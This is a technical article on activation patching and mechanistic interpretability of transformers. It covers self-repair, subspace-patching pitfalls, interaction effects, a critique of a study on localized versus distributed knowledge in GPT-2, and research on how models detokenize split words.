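Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022, when they removed the heads that copy the name and others took over. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. The title refers to the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

One experiment used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given person played. In each run, the researchers replaced one layer's output with the output that layer produced on other prompts. They then measured the direct effect of every later layer, meaning what that layer adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, excluding any effect that passes through further layers.

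When an attention layer that had been promoting the answer was removed from Chinchilla, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

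Ablation alone therefore underestimates the importance of some components. If a layer adds 1 to the correct answer's logit and later layers make up for 0.7 of that when the layer is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an effect of this size is usually still visible, so researchers are more likely to misjudge such a component's importance than to miss the component.

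Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to small models, single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In measurements of every head in Pythia-1B over 1 million tokens, many heads showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

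Some of the repair comes from normalization rather than backups. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the model's makes the final vector shorter, so the normalization before the logits amplifies what remains. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair even though no attention or MLP layer comes after them in that design. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

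Another part of the repair came from a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when the head is removed. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The apparent repair may thus be largely a side effect of mechanisms that serve other purposes.

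*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found related behavior in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which indicates that the next layer responds directly to that output. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

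A layer may erase part of the previous layer's output, so it is risky to infer from one layer's output what the model will use later. This erasure appeared in OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, so it is not confined to large models. It did not appear in GPT-2, so it gives no reason to doubt the results from that model. Patrawala and colleagues did not test Pythia.

### The subspace illusion

If a representation is spread over many neurons, replacing single neurons will miss it. Replacing a whole layer will find it, along with everything else that the layer carries. Researchers have therefore tried to patch a single direction in the space of activations, usually one that they find by training. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations on two prompts, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their components along a direction $v$ of length 1. Patching from A into B gives

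$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer even if the model does not normally use $v$. The trouble arises when $v$ combines two unrelated directions at right angles to each other:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

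The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but has no influence on later computation. The dormant direction could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts. Patching either one alone does nothing. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the components of the two activations along the disconnected direction, patching along $v$ gives

$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

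The difference along the disconnected direction now also moves the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the answer. The patch has created a pathway that the model did not use on either prompt.

This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2's MLP layers that seemed to encode the order of the names in the two-name task, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found similar directions for facts, which may help explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that does not store it. They also found a direction for the two-name task that passed further checks, and they consider patches to the residual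 stream less prone to the problem.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the training method under criticism, replied in January 2024 and rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested directions by discarding the disconnected part and checking whether the patch still worked. The reply applies this test to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which returns its input $x$. Its three hidden units take the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the third unit carries the signal. Patching this unit to change the input from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, as it should. After discarding the disconnected part, the output is only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that everyone agrees is right.

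The reply also disputes the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the patches shifted the logit difference. They also considered whether the two directions might both be real parts of the computation that normally cancel each other out, but thought it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such a pair.

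Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about what it means. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version of the original paper published at a conference in 2024. Liu and Chen's later experiments with planted mechanisms support the concern about trained searches. On either view, if patching a trained direction changes the answer but patching the layer's whole output does not, the result is poor evidence that the layer performs the computation in an ordinary run.

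### What patching one component at a time can miss

Researchers often measure attention heads separately and then combine the results into an account of a circuit. Kadu and colleagues ask whether this is legitimate. For example, if patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the effect might be different after an earlier head has changed.

Suppose that component A feeds component B, and that the single numbers $a$ and $b$ summarize their outputs. In the simplest case, $a$ starts at 0 and $b$ normally equals $a$. Patching A changes $a$, and B recomputes to match, so the model stays on the line $b = a$. Patching B changes $b$ but leaves A alone, so the model stays on the line $a = 0$. Now consider the term

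$$a(b - a)$$

The term $a(b-a)$ is zero on both lines, $a = 0$ and $b = a$, so a mechanism with the score $b$ and another with the score $b + 5a(b-a)$ give identical results in every experiment that patches one component at a time. If researchers set $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ together, the scores are 2 and 7. More generally, if A starts at $a_0$ and B normally equals $ma + c$, the hidden term is $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$.

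Kadu and colleagues calculate how much can hide in this way if the score is a polynomial of degree 3 or less. With two components, such a polynomial has ten independent terms: 1, $a$, $b$, $a^2$, $ab$, $b^2$, $a^3$, $a^2b$, $ab^2$ and $b^3$. Single patches impose only seven independent constraints, which leaves 30.0% of the dimensions unseen. With $k$ components, the unseen share is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 3k}{\binom{k+3}{3}}$$

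For five components this is 1 − 16/56, or 71.4%.

These figures hold for idealized affine connections, in which B is a constant multiple of A plus a constant. With other connections, fewer terms can go undetected. With the normalization step that transformers use, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected, and with the softmax function, which computes attention weights, no polynomial term can.

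The researchers then examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single patches could in principle distinguish all polynomials of degree 3 or less, because the activations did not lie exactly on two lines. But the evidence from single patches was often weak. In 171 runs, patching both components together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. This measures how easily researchers could detect such an interaction if it existed, not whether the models contain one.

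To find out whether one exists, researchers have to patch both components. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is set to $u$ and B's to $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. The test is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

If B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed, $T$ is zero. Patching one component at a time generally leaves out two of the four measurements, $Y(u,v)$ and $Y(u,0)$.

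Kadu and colleagues ran all four on the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small. A was one of the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from the repeated name, and B was one of the heads that copy the right name. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size across the states tested, and the largest deviation was typically 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, the interaction was again small for all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory.

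Single patches can miss an interaction or barely constrain it, and fitting a curve to their results does not solve the problem. A polynomial fitted to the single-patch data predicted $T$ with a median error of 7.45 logits, whereas assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010. In the best-understood circuit, however, the measured effect of one head carried over almost unchanged.

This result is only narrowly reassuring, because the experiment fixed B's output and so excluded the main way A influences B, which is by changing where B attends. The result also doesn't contradict the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit. They measured how each head interacts with everything else that differs between two prompts, while Kadu and colleagues measured how two fixed outputs combine.

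### Several circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several different circuits can explain the same behavior. The OR circuit is a simple example, because the routes through A and B each produce the answer alone. If A is in layer 3 and B is in layer 8, one researcher could place the computation in layer 3 and another in layer 8, and each could show that their chosen component is sufficient.

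The same components can also fit more than one description. Wu and colleagues point out that a network computing $x - x + x$ returns its input, but either positive term can be described as copying the input while the other two terms cancel.

Some researchers start from a hypothesis. They propose an algorithm, search the activations for its variables, and measure how often patching changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. They test a random sample of inputs because testing every case is rarely feasible. A high score shows that the algorithm fits, but the ambiguity remains because researchers usually compare only a few of the vast number of possible algorithms.

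A small circuit that reproduces a behavior is evidence that the model has a local way of producing it. To argue that this is the only way, researchers also need to disable the circuit and show that the behavior disappears.

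## The claim that definitions are local and reasoning is distributed

In April 2025, a study of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model proposed that the model stores definitions in one place and spreads associative reasoning over many layers. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of texts, in this case 9,958 abstracts about epilepsy from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The abstracts contain the word "epilepsy" 20,595 times, "seizure" 13,921 times and "EEG" (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) 11,674 times. The author trained the model in two configurations and used its loss on validation data to decide when to stop.

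The method is called CLAP (Causal Layer Attribution via Activation Patching). The clean prompt was a question with its correct answer, and the corrupted prompt was the same question with an incorrect one. The author patched activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one module at a time, and measured recovery by the logit difference between the two answers.

The conclusion rests on three results:

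| Module, as the study names it | Type of question | Reported recovery | The author's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feedforward layer | Association | 56% | Associative knowledge is distributed over several layers |
| Final output layer | Definition | 100% | Definitional knowledge is localized |
| Convolutional layer | Association | 13.6% | Low-level features contribute little to high-level reasoning |

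The author also cites the larger clean logit difference for the definition question as support for localized definitions. According to the abstract, the differences between layers were statistically significant, and the success of editing a model depends on the type of task. The author acknowledges that the texts cover only epilepsy, that GPT-2 may not represent other architectures, and that patching can give false positives through indirect causal pathways.

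Some of the design choices are sound. The author followed Zhang and Nanda's recommendation to change words instead of adding random noise, and used the logit difference, the metric that Heimersheim and Nanda favor for exploring a model. The question is also reasonable to ask of a small model. The problems are with the three percentages and what the author infers from them.

### Three percentages on different scales

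For the first association result, the printed scores are 0.76 in the clean run, −0.34 in the corrupted run and 0.43 after the patch. The standard recovery formula gives

$$\frac{0.43 - (-0.34)}{0.76 - (-0.34)} = \frac{0.77}{1.10} = 70\%$$

The reported 56% comes from leaving the corrupted score out of this formula, since 0.43/0.76 is 56.6%. On that ratio, 0% does not mean that the patch had no effect. A patch with no effect would leave the score at −0.34 and get −45%, and if the corrupted run already favored the correct answer, it would get a positive percentage.

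The third result has a different problem. The clean and corrupted scores were 1.5887 apart, and the patch closed 1.3727 of that gap:

$$\frac{1.3727}{1.5887} = 86.4\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.864 = 13.6\%$$

The 13.6% is therefore the share that the patch did not recover. The effect is large, not minimal as the author presents it, so the inference that this module contributes only marginally does not follow.

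On a common scale, the three recoveries are 70%, 100% and 86.4%. If high recovery at one module indicates localized knowledge, as the author assumes for definitions, both association results also point toward localization. Even the uncorrected 56% would not have shown that the remaining 44% lies in other layers, because the effects of layers are often not additive.

The effects behind these percentages are also small. A logit difference of 0.76 makes the correct answer about 2.1 times as probable as the incorrect one. In the corrupted run, the incorrect answer was about 1.4 times as probable as the correct one. After the patch, the correct answer was about 1.5 times as probable as the incorrect one. For comparison, the average logit difference in the TransformerLens demo of the two-name task corresponds to the correct answer being about 35 times as probable.

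### The output layer and the definition

Copying the final logits always gives 100% recovery, so that result for the definition question was guaranteed. The same patch would have given 100% for the association questions too.

Parts of the paper describe the operation as swapping weights between the clean and corrupted runs. This can't be what happened. The two runs use the same model, and a model's weights are identical for every prompt. Replacing the output layer's weights with themselves leaves the corrupted score as it was:

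$$\frac{\text{corrupted} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = 0$$

Copying weights between two runs of the same model would give 0% recovery at every layer. Since the study reports recoveries well above zero, the author must have copied activations, and the word "weights" is a slip. Exchanging weights between the two training configurations could change the output, but that would compare two ways of training a model rather than a correct answer with an incorrect one. The slip matters because "knowledge is localized in the output layer" sounds like a claim about weights, but the experiment tested activations.

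The definition question has another weakness. Its corrupted run had a logit difference of +0.97, so the model still gave the correct answer about 2.6 times the probability of the incorrect one, even though the prompt contained the incorrect answer. Patching therefore had no lost answer to restore. The logit difference in this corrupted run was even larger than the 0.76 for the correct association in the clean run.

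A preference that survives the corruption may reflect knowledge of the definition, or it may equally reflect a general bias toward one word regardless of the question, just as GPT-2 small prefers "John" to "Mary" by about 1 logit. Either way, it weakens the argument from the larger clean logit difference, because part of that difference remains after the corruption. The size of a logit difference also measures only how strongly a model prefers one answer, not how many components produced that preference.

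### The convolutional layer is an MLP layer

The module that the study calls convolutional is labeled "Conv1D (3072, 768)", a name that comes from the software. GPT-2 has no convolutional layers in the usual sense. In an image network, a convolution combines neighboring points of the picture, and early convolutions typically pick up simple features such as edges, so the phrase "low-level features" fits that setting.

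Most researchers who work with GPT-2 in Python load it through a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models. The library's source code for GPT-2 uses the class `Conv1D` for every large matrix inside a layer. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small filled in, the four are:

| Module | Role | Label (outputs, inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| `attn.c_attn` | Computes queries, keys and values for the attention heads | Conv1D (2304, 768) |
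| `attn.c_proj` | Combines the heads' outputs | Conv1D (768, 768) |
| `mlp.c_fc` | First step of the MLP layer | Conv1D (3072, 768) |
| `mlp.c_proj` | Second step of the MLP layer | Conv1D (768, 3072) |

Only one of them matches, and it is the matrix $W_{in}$ from the MLP formula in the first section. Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* says the `Conv1D` class "basically works like a linear layer but the weights are transposed". The name goes back to OpenAI's first GPT. In *Some clarification on Conv1D*, a user of the company's forum ran random inputs through a `Conv1D` module with random weights and confirmed that an ordinary linear function gives the same output.

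The name makes some sense because the module applies a linear function separately at each position, as does a convolution that covers only one position at a time. But such a convolution doesn't combine neighboring tokens, so it is no lower-level than the rest of the MLP layer.

The class stores its weights transposed, so someone who printed the shape of the stored matrix instead of the module's label would see (3072, 768) for the second step of the MLP layer. The shape is therefore ambiguous, but on either reading the module belongs to an MLP layer and is not a convolution over tokens.

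"Feedforward layer" is another name for an MLP layer, so the two association results concern the same kind of module. In the code, the MLP layer takes no further input after the first matrix, so replacing that matrix's output at every position determines the output of the whole MLP layer. If both results came from the same layer, they were the same intervention under two names, and the gap between 70% and 86% would reflect the prompts. We can't tell from the label alone whether they did, because each of the model's 12 layers contains one module of this shape.

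The author nevertheless drew a different lesson from each result, one about distributed knowledge and the other about low-level features. With the percentages corrected and the module identified, both results show only that restoring an MLP layer recovered most of the preference for the correct answer.

### The answer was already in the prompt

A more basic difficulty is that the prompt in the two-name task stops just before the answer, while the input already includes the answer in the CLAP study, whose scores come from the position after it.

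In an invented example, the clean prompt is "What does an EEG record? Brainwaves" and the corrupted prompt is "What does an EEG record? Heartbeats". A language model predicts the next token at each position. Its prediction at the question mark shows which answer it would give. Its prediction at the end of the prompt is for the token after "Brainwaves" or "Heartbeats", most likely a period or the start of a new sentence. The logit difference between the two answers at that point measures which of them the model is more likely to write when one has just appeared.

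Moving the measurement back to the question mark would not help. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so the model computes the same logits there in both runs. The clean and corrupted scores are then equal, and the recovery formula becomes

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{0}{0}$$

In this design, the activations are the same across runs at the point where the model produces its answer, so patching them there has no effect. The runs differ only after that point, because of the answer the researcher supplied.

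The scores in the first association result fit this explanation well. The model favored the correct answer when the prompt contained it (+0.76) and the incorrect answer when the prompt contained that instead (−0.34). A model with no stored information about epilepsy but a mild tendency to repeat recent words would give the same pattern. Transformers have mechanisms for repeating earlier text, including the two-layer mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in very small models. The scores don't prove that the model was repeating words, because stored knowledge of the association would produce the same signs, and the study has no control that separates the two explanations.

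The high recoveries in the MLP layers may have a similarly simple explanation, at least for the first layer. Only one layer of attention heads precedes it, so the vector at each position still depends heavily on the token there. Because the two prompts differ only in the answer, restoring this MLP layer's output at the answer's position gives later layers some evidence that the prompt contained the correct word. The wrong word's embedding is still in the residual stream, which would explain why recovery is incomplete. On this account, the patch passes on the identity of a word in the prompt and need not involve any association between medical terms.

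The same objection applies to the definition question, though its scores look different. The model preferred the correct answer there even after reading the incorrect one, so repetition cannot fully explain the scores. But a score of +0.97 could come from a baseline preference for one of the words, knowledge of the definition, or both. A prompt with an unrelated question and the same two answers would have helped distinguish these explanations. If the preference persisted, it would have little to do with the definition.

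### Two kinds of question at two different layers

Even if the prompts had worked as intended, the study would not have compared definitions with associations, because it patched the two at different places.

| Module patched | Definition | Association |
|---|---|---|
| MLP module | No result | 70% and 86.4%, as recalculated |
| Final output layer | 100%, guaranteed | No result, but also guaranteed to be 100% |

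A difference between 100% and 70% could come from the type of question or from the layer, because the design changes both at once. The results in the bottom row of the table are guaranteed, so only the top row could provide a meaningful comparison, and one of its two cells is empty. If restoring the MLP module had also recovered 70% for the definition, there would have been no measured difference between the two kinds of knowledge.

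The labels for the kinds of question also shift. By the end of the abstract, "definitional knowledge" has become "factual knowledge". "Associative knowledge" becomes "high-level reasoning" in one place and "associative reasoning" in the discussion, but association and reasoning are different. Knowing that seizures and EEG recordings go together is an association, and a model can learn it as a direct link between words that often occur near each other. Both terms appear more than once per abstract, on average, in the fine-tuning texts. Answering such a question doesn't require the model to derive an intermediate result and then use it.

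Multi-step reasoning requires a model to use one retrieved fact to find another. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first retrieve Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. It could skip the first step if "Dallas" and "Austin" occur together often enough in its training data, but the question at least has two steps to look for. An association question has no clear second step. A definition question may also depend on associations. For example, a model could complete a definition of "seizure" with "electrical" because the words often occur together. The study may therefore have compared two forms of one-step recall, and its results do not bear on how a model reasons.

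### Claims without an experiment behind them

The abstract reports significant layer-specific effects with p < 0.01, but the paper shows no statistical test, and the printed results do not seem sufficient for one. Each recovery value comes from one set of scores. Repeating the patch would add no information, because a transformer with its random components switched off gives the same scores every time it runs on the same prompt. To estimate how much recovery varies, a researcher needs many questions of each type and has to treat each question as one observation.

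A significant difference between layers would also be the wrong result to look for. In almost any patching experiment, some layers matter more than others. The claim is that the difference between layers depends on the type of question, and testing it requires four measurements. Let $R$ be the average recovery for a type of question at a given layer:

$$D = (R_{\text{definition, layer A}} - R_{\text{definition, layer B}}) - (R_{\text{association, layer A}} - R_{\text{association, layer B}})$$

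If both types of question depend on the two layers in the same way, $D$ is zero. Apart from measurements that the design guarantees, the study measures at most two of the four terms at any pair of layers.

The statement about editing has no experiment behind it either. Editing a model means changing its weights so that it gives a new answer from then on, and researchers normally check that the new answer also appears when they rephrase the question and that unrelated answers stay the same. A patch does not change the weights. In the discussion, the author distinguishes between locating a fact and editing it, and warns that a patch can change the output without revealing where the model stores anything. That warning is correct, but it counts against the abstract's claims that the paper shows editing depends on the type of task and reconciles conflicting findings about editing. Researchers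 who edited models directly found that locating a fact does not always help in editing it.

The limits that the author lists are real, but the main problem is that the 100% score at the output layer is guaranteed and the other scores are read after the answer. Extending the work to more medical topics, other architectures or multimodal models, as the author suggests, would repeat both flaws.

### A version that could be tested

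The hypothesis could still be true, since none of this is evidence against it. A model might well retrieve a definition in a few neighboring layers and need many more to combine several pieces of information. The 2025 results are compatible with both this hypothesis and its opposite.

A better experiment would end the prompt before the answer and change the question instead. For example, the correct completion of the invented prompt "An EEG records the activity of the" is "brain". Replacing "EEG" with "ECG", a recording of the heart, changes it to "heart". A matching prompt with a second step would be "The organ whose activity an EEG records is inside the", where the same replacement changes the answer from "skull" to "chest". Both prompts require knowing which organ is recorded, but the second also requires knowing where that organ is.

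Researchers would first need to check whether the model can answer such questions. A model as small as GPT-2 may get many of the two-step ones wrong, and patching its activations in those cases would reveal little about reasoning. The two abbreviations must also have the same number of tokens, and each answer must be identifiable from a single token, which rules out most full definitions. For the remaining prompts, researchers could patch the output of every attention and MLP layer at every position, in both directions, and compare the two kinds of question layer by layer.

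"Local" and "distributed" would then need a number. If $e_l$ is the effect of patching layer $l$, and none of the effects is negative, one option is the effective number of layers:

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_l e_l\right)^2}{\sum_l e_l^2}$$

$N$ is 1 if a single layer has all the effect, 12 if 12 layers have equal effects, and about 1.5 if two layers have effects of 0.8 and 0.2. The measure doesn't capture interactions between layers, so it could only supplement tests that patch several layers together. But it would let researchers compare definitions and two-step questions on the same scale.

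A higher $N$ for two-step questions would be some evidence that reasoning is distributed, but not enough on its own. Suppose one layer links "EEG" to "brain" and a later layer links "brain" to "skull". If the two layers have equal effects, $N$ is 2 for the two-step question and 1 for the definition, even though the reasoning consists of two local computations, each in a single layer. To establish that reasoning is distributed, researchers would have to show that the second step, or the combination of the two steps, depends on many components, none of which can perform it alone.

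## How the layers build the meaning of a word

Many words reach a model in pieces, which it must combine into a representation of the whole word before it can use what it has learned about that word. This step is called detokenization. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", neither of which has much to do with politics by itself. Detokenization is a good place to look for a local computation because it needs little beyond the word's own tokens.

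### Joining the pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied detokenization in twelve models, mainly in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They took words that the tokenizer normally encodes as one token, such as "poor", and fed them to the model as two tokens, "po" and "or". The model's vector for the intact word then shows what a successful reconstruction looks like. Busigin and Pinter call their measure of success canonicity:

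$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(x_{\text{split}},\, x_{\text{whole}}\big)$$

The two vectors are the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and at the intact word, both after the second-to-last layer. A canonicity of 1 means they point in the same direction.

The model's top prediction for the next token after a split word matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology" after "ad + vanced", but predicted "raft" and "iet" after "advance + d", as if the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

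For the patching experiments, Busigin and Pinter paired split words that share one piece. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly.

| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

This design separates the effects of the attention heads from those of the MLP layers. When two words share their last piece, the vectors at that position start out the same, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. When they share their first piece, the heads can carry nearly the same information from it, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

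The researchers copied activations at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far this moved the failed run toward the successful word, for example whether the run on "err + or" ended with a vector like the one for "poor". They scored the change with the usual recovery formula, using cosine similarity instead of the logit difference. Without a patch, the similarity to the successful word was about 0.43 in the failed runs and 0.95 in the successful ones.

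In pairs that differ in the first piece, copying the output of the layer 1 attention heads closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Among the MLP layers, layer 2 closed the most, at 28%. In pairs that differ in the last piece, copying the output of the layer 1 heads closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The 1% follows almost directly from the design, because the heads write nearly the same vector when the first piece is the same. The design doesn't explain the MLP's 53% in the same way, because the failed word's last piece is still in the residual stream after the patch.

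Attention in early layers moves information between neighboring words all the time, so the effect might have had little to do with joining the pieces of a word. To check, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The patch also raised the share of failed runs whose top prediction matched the one for the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying the activation from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

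Most of the attention effect came from three heads. Patching one of them alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching the other two together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so the effects of components again did not simply add up.

Setting the output of the layer 1 MLP to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP lowered it by a similar amount, while removing any MLP after layer 3 left it above 0.93. The 0.17 drop for layer 1 is about a third of the gap between 0.95 and 0.43, the similarity of the failed runs to the successful word. Detokenization in Llama 2 therefore happens in the first few layers, but no single component in them accounts for all of it.

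Words split into more pieces take more layers to build. Busigin and Pinter paired splits such as "ant + ic + ipa + tion" and "part + ic + ipa + tion", which differ only in the first piece, and copied the whole residual stream at the last piece. The copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three pieces and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces relay information to the last one. Replacing the vectors at all the middle pieces with those from the failed run lowered canonicity by up to 9% in words of three pieces and 21% in words of five. In the longer words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting one position at a time, which suggests that the middle pieces partly compensate for one another.

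### Position encoding and depth

Six of the twelve models are small. The table shows how much of the gap the researchers closed by copying the whole residual stream after layer 1, and the first layer at which copying it closed at least 80% of the gap. Copying the whole stream is bound to work in late layers, so how early it works is more informative.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Closed after layer 1 | 80% layer, two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
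|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-2 large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, for comparison | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each absolute position. Pythia and Llama use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so how well they match depends on the distance between the tokens. Of the twelve models, all six with rotary encoding reached 80% by layer 3 for words in two pieces, while all five with learned positions took until layer 5 or later. Size does not explain the difference, and neither do training data or the tokenizer. GPT-J and GPT-Neo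 share both, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, compared with layer 5 for GPT-Neo.

The order of steps within a layer does not explain it either. Since the heads and the MLP of a Pythia layer work in parallel, GPT-2 should need fewer layers than Pythia for a step that requires attention first and an MLP second, but it needs more. (GPT-Neo's figures call for some caution, because its word pairs had to differ in canonicity by only 0.05, against 0.15 or more for the GPT-2 and Pythia models in the table.)

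In all twelve models, attention heads acted first and an MLP second, but this process extends over many more layers in GPT-2 large and XL than in Llama 2. The 2025 claim that definitions are local was also based on GPT-2 models. If GPT-2 small resembles the larger versions, it spreads even the recognition of a split word over several layers.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with rotary encoding can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which token is nearby. They have not tested this, and evidence from GPT-2 small complicates it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, calculated from the weights alone where the heads in layer 0 tend to attend. The input to this layer is just a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$, so the score that determines how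 much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ combine the head's query and key weights, and $\sigma$ comes from normalization. Multiplying out gives six terms, which separate the influence of the tokens from that of their positions.

The term with $e_i W e_j$ depends on position only through the normalization. In head 7, the vocabulary tokens with the highest values for "iens" are "sap" and then "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across all tokens, this term distinguished frequent two-token sequences from others with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terms that depend on position favor nearby tokens, and head 7's attention also favored nearby tokens in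 real text.

GPT-2 small can thus find the right piece of a word in its first layer, even though it uses learned position embeddings. The bias toward nearby tokens may still be too coarse to pick out the previous one reliably, and even when the head attends to the right piece, later layers may not be able to use the information the head moves. The analysis is unusual because it locates part of the process in the weights, whereas patching locates it only in the activations.

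### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, also worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and reached the same finding, that attention gathers the pieces before MLP layers produce the word. They describe the second step as retrieval from an "inner lexicon", a vocabulary stored in the model's MLP layers that extends beyond the tokenizer's list.

Part of the evidence comes from words that are split into several tokens. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last token of such a word and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to produce the word. The model's internal lexicon may lack these words, or the prompt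 may fail to draw them out.

They also tested whether the MLP outputs are necessary. In words such as "eat + ing", they removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the full word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. This fall is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used resemblance to the word's embedding both to choose which outputs to remove and to decide whether the word counted as identified.

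A second experiment avoids this circularity. The model had to name the capital of a country whose name the researchers had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after removing random MLP outputs, and 41% after removing those that resembled the country's name. The outputs that resembled the name evidently matter for using the word as well as for identifying it. However, the random outputs might have come from less sensitive layers, so a control matched for depth would be stronger.

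Busigin and Pinter dispute that the model looks words up. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4 before the model added it to the stream. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a step or a threshold.

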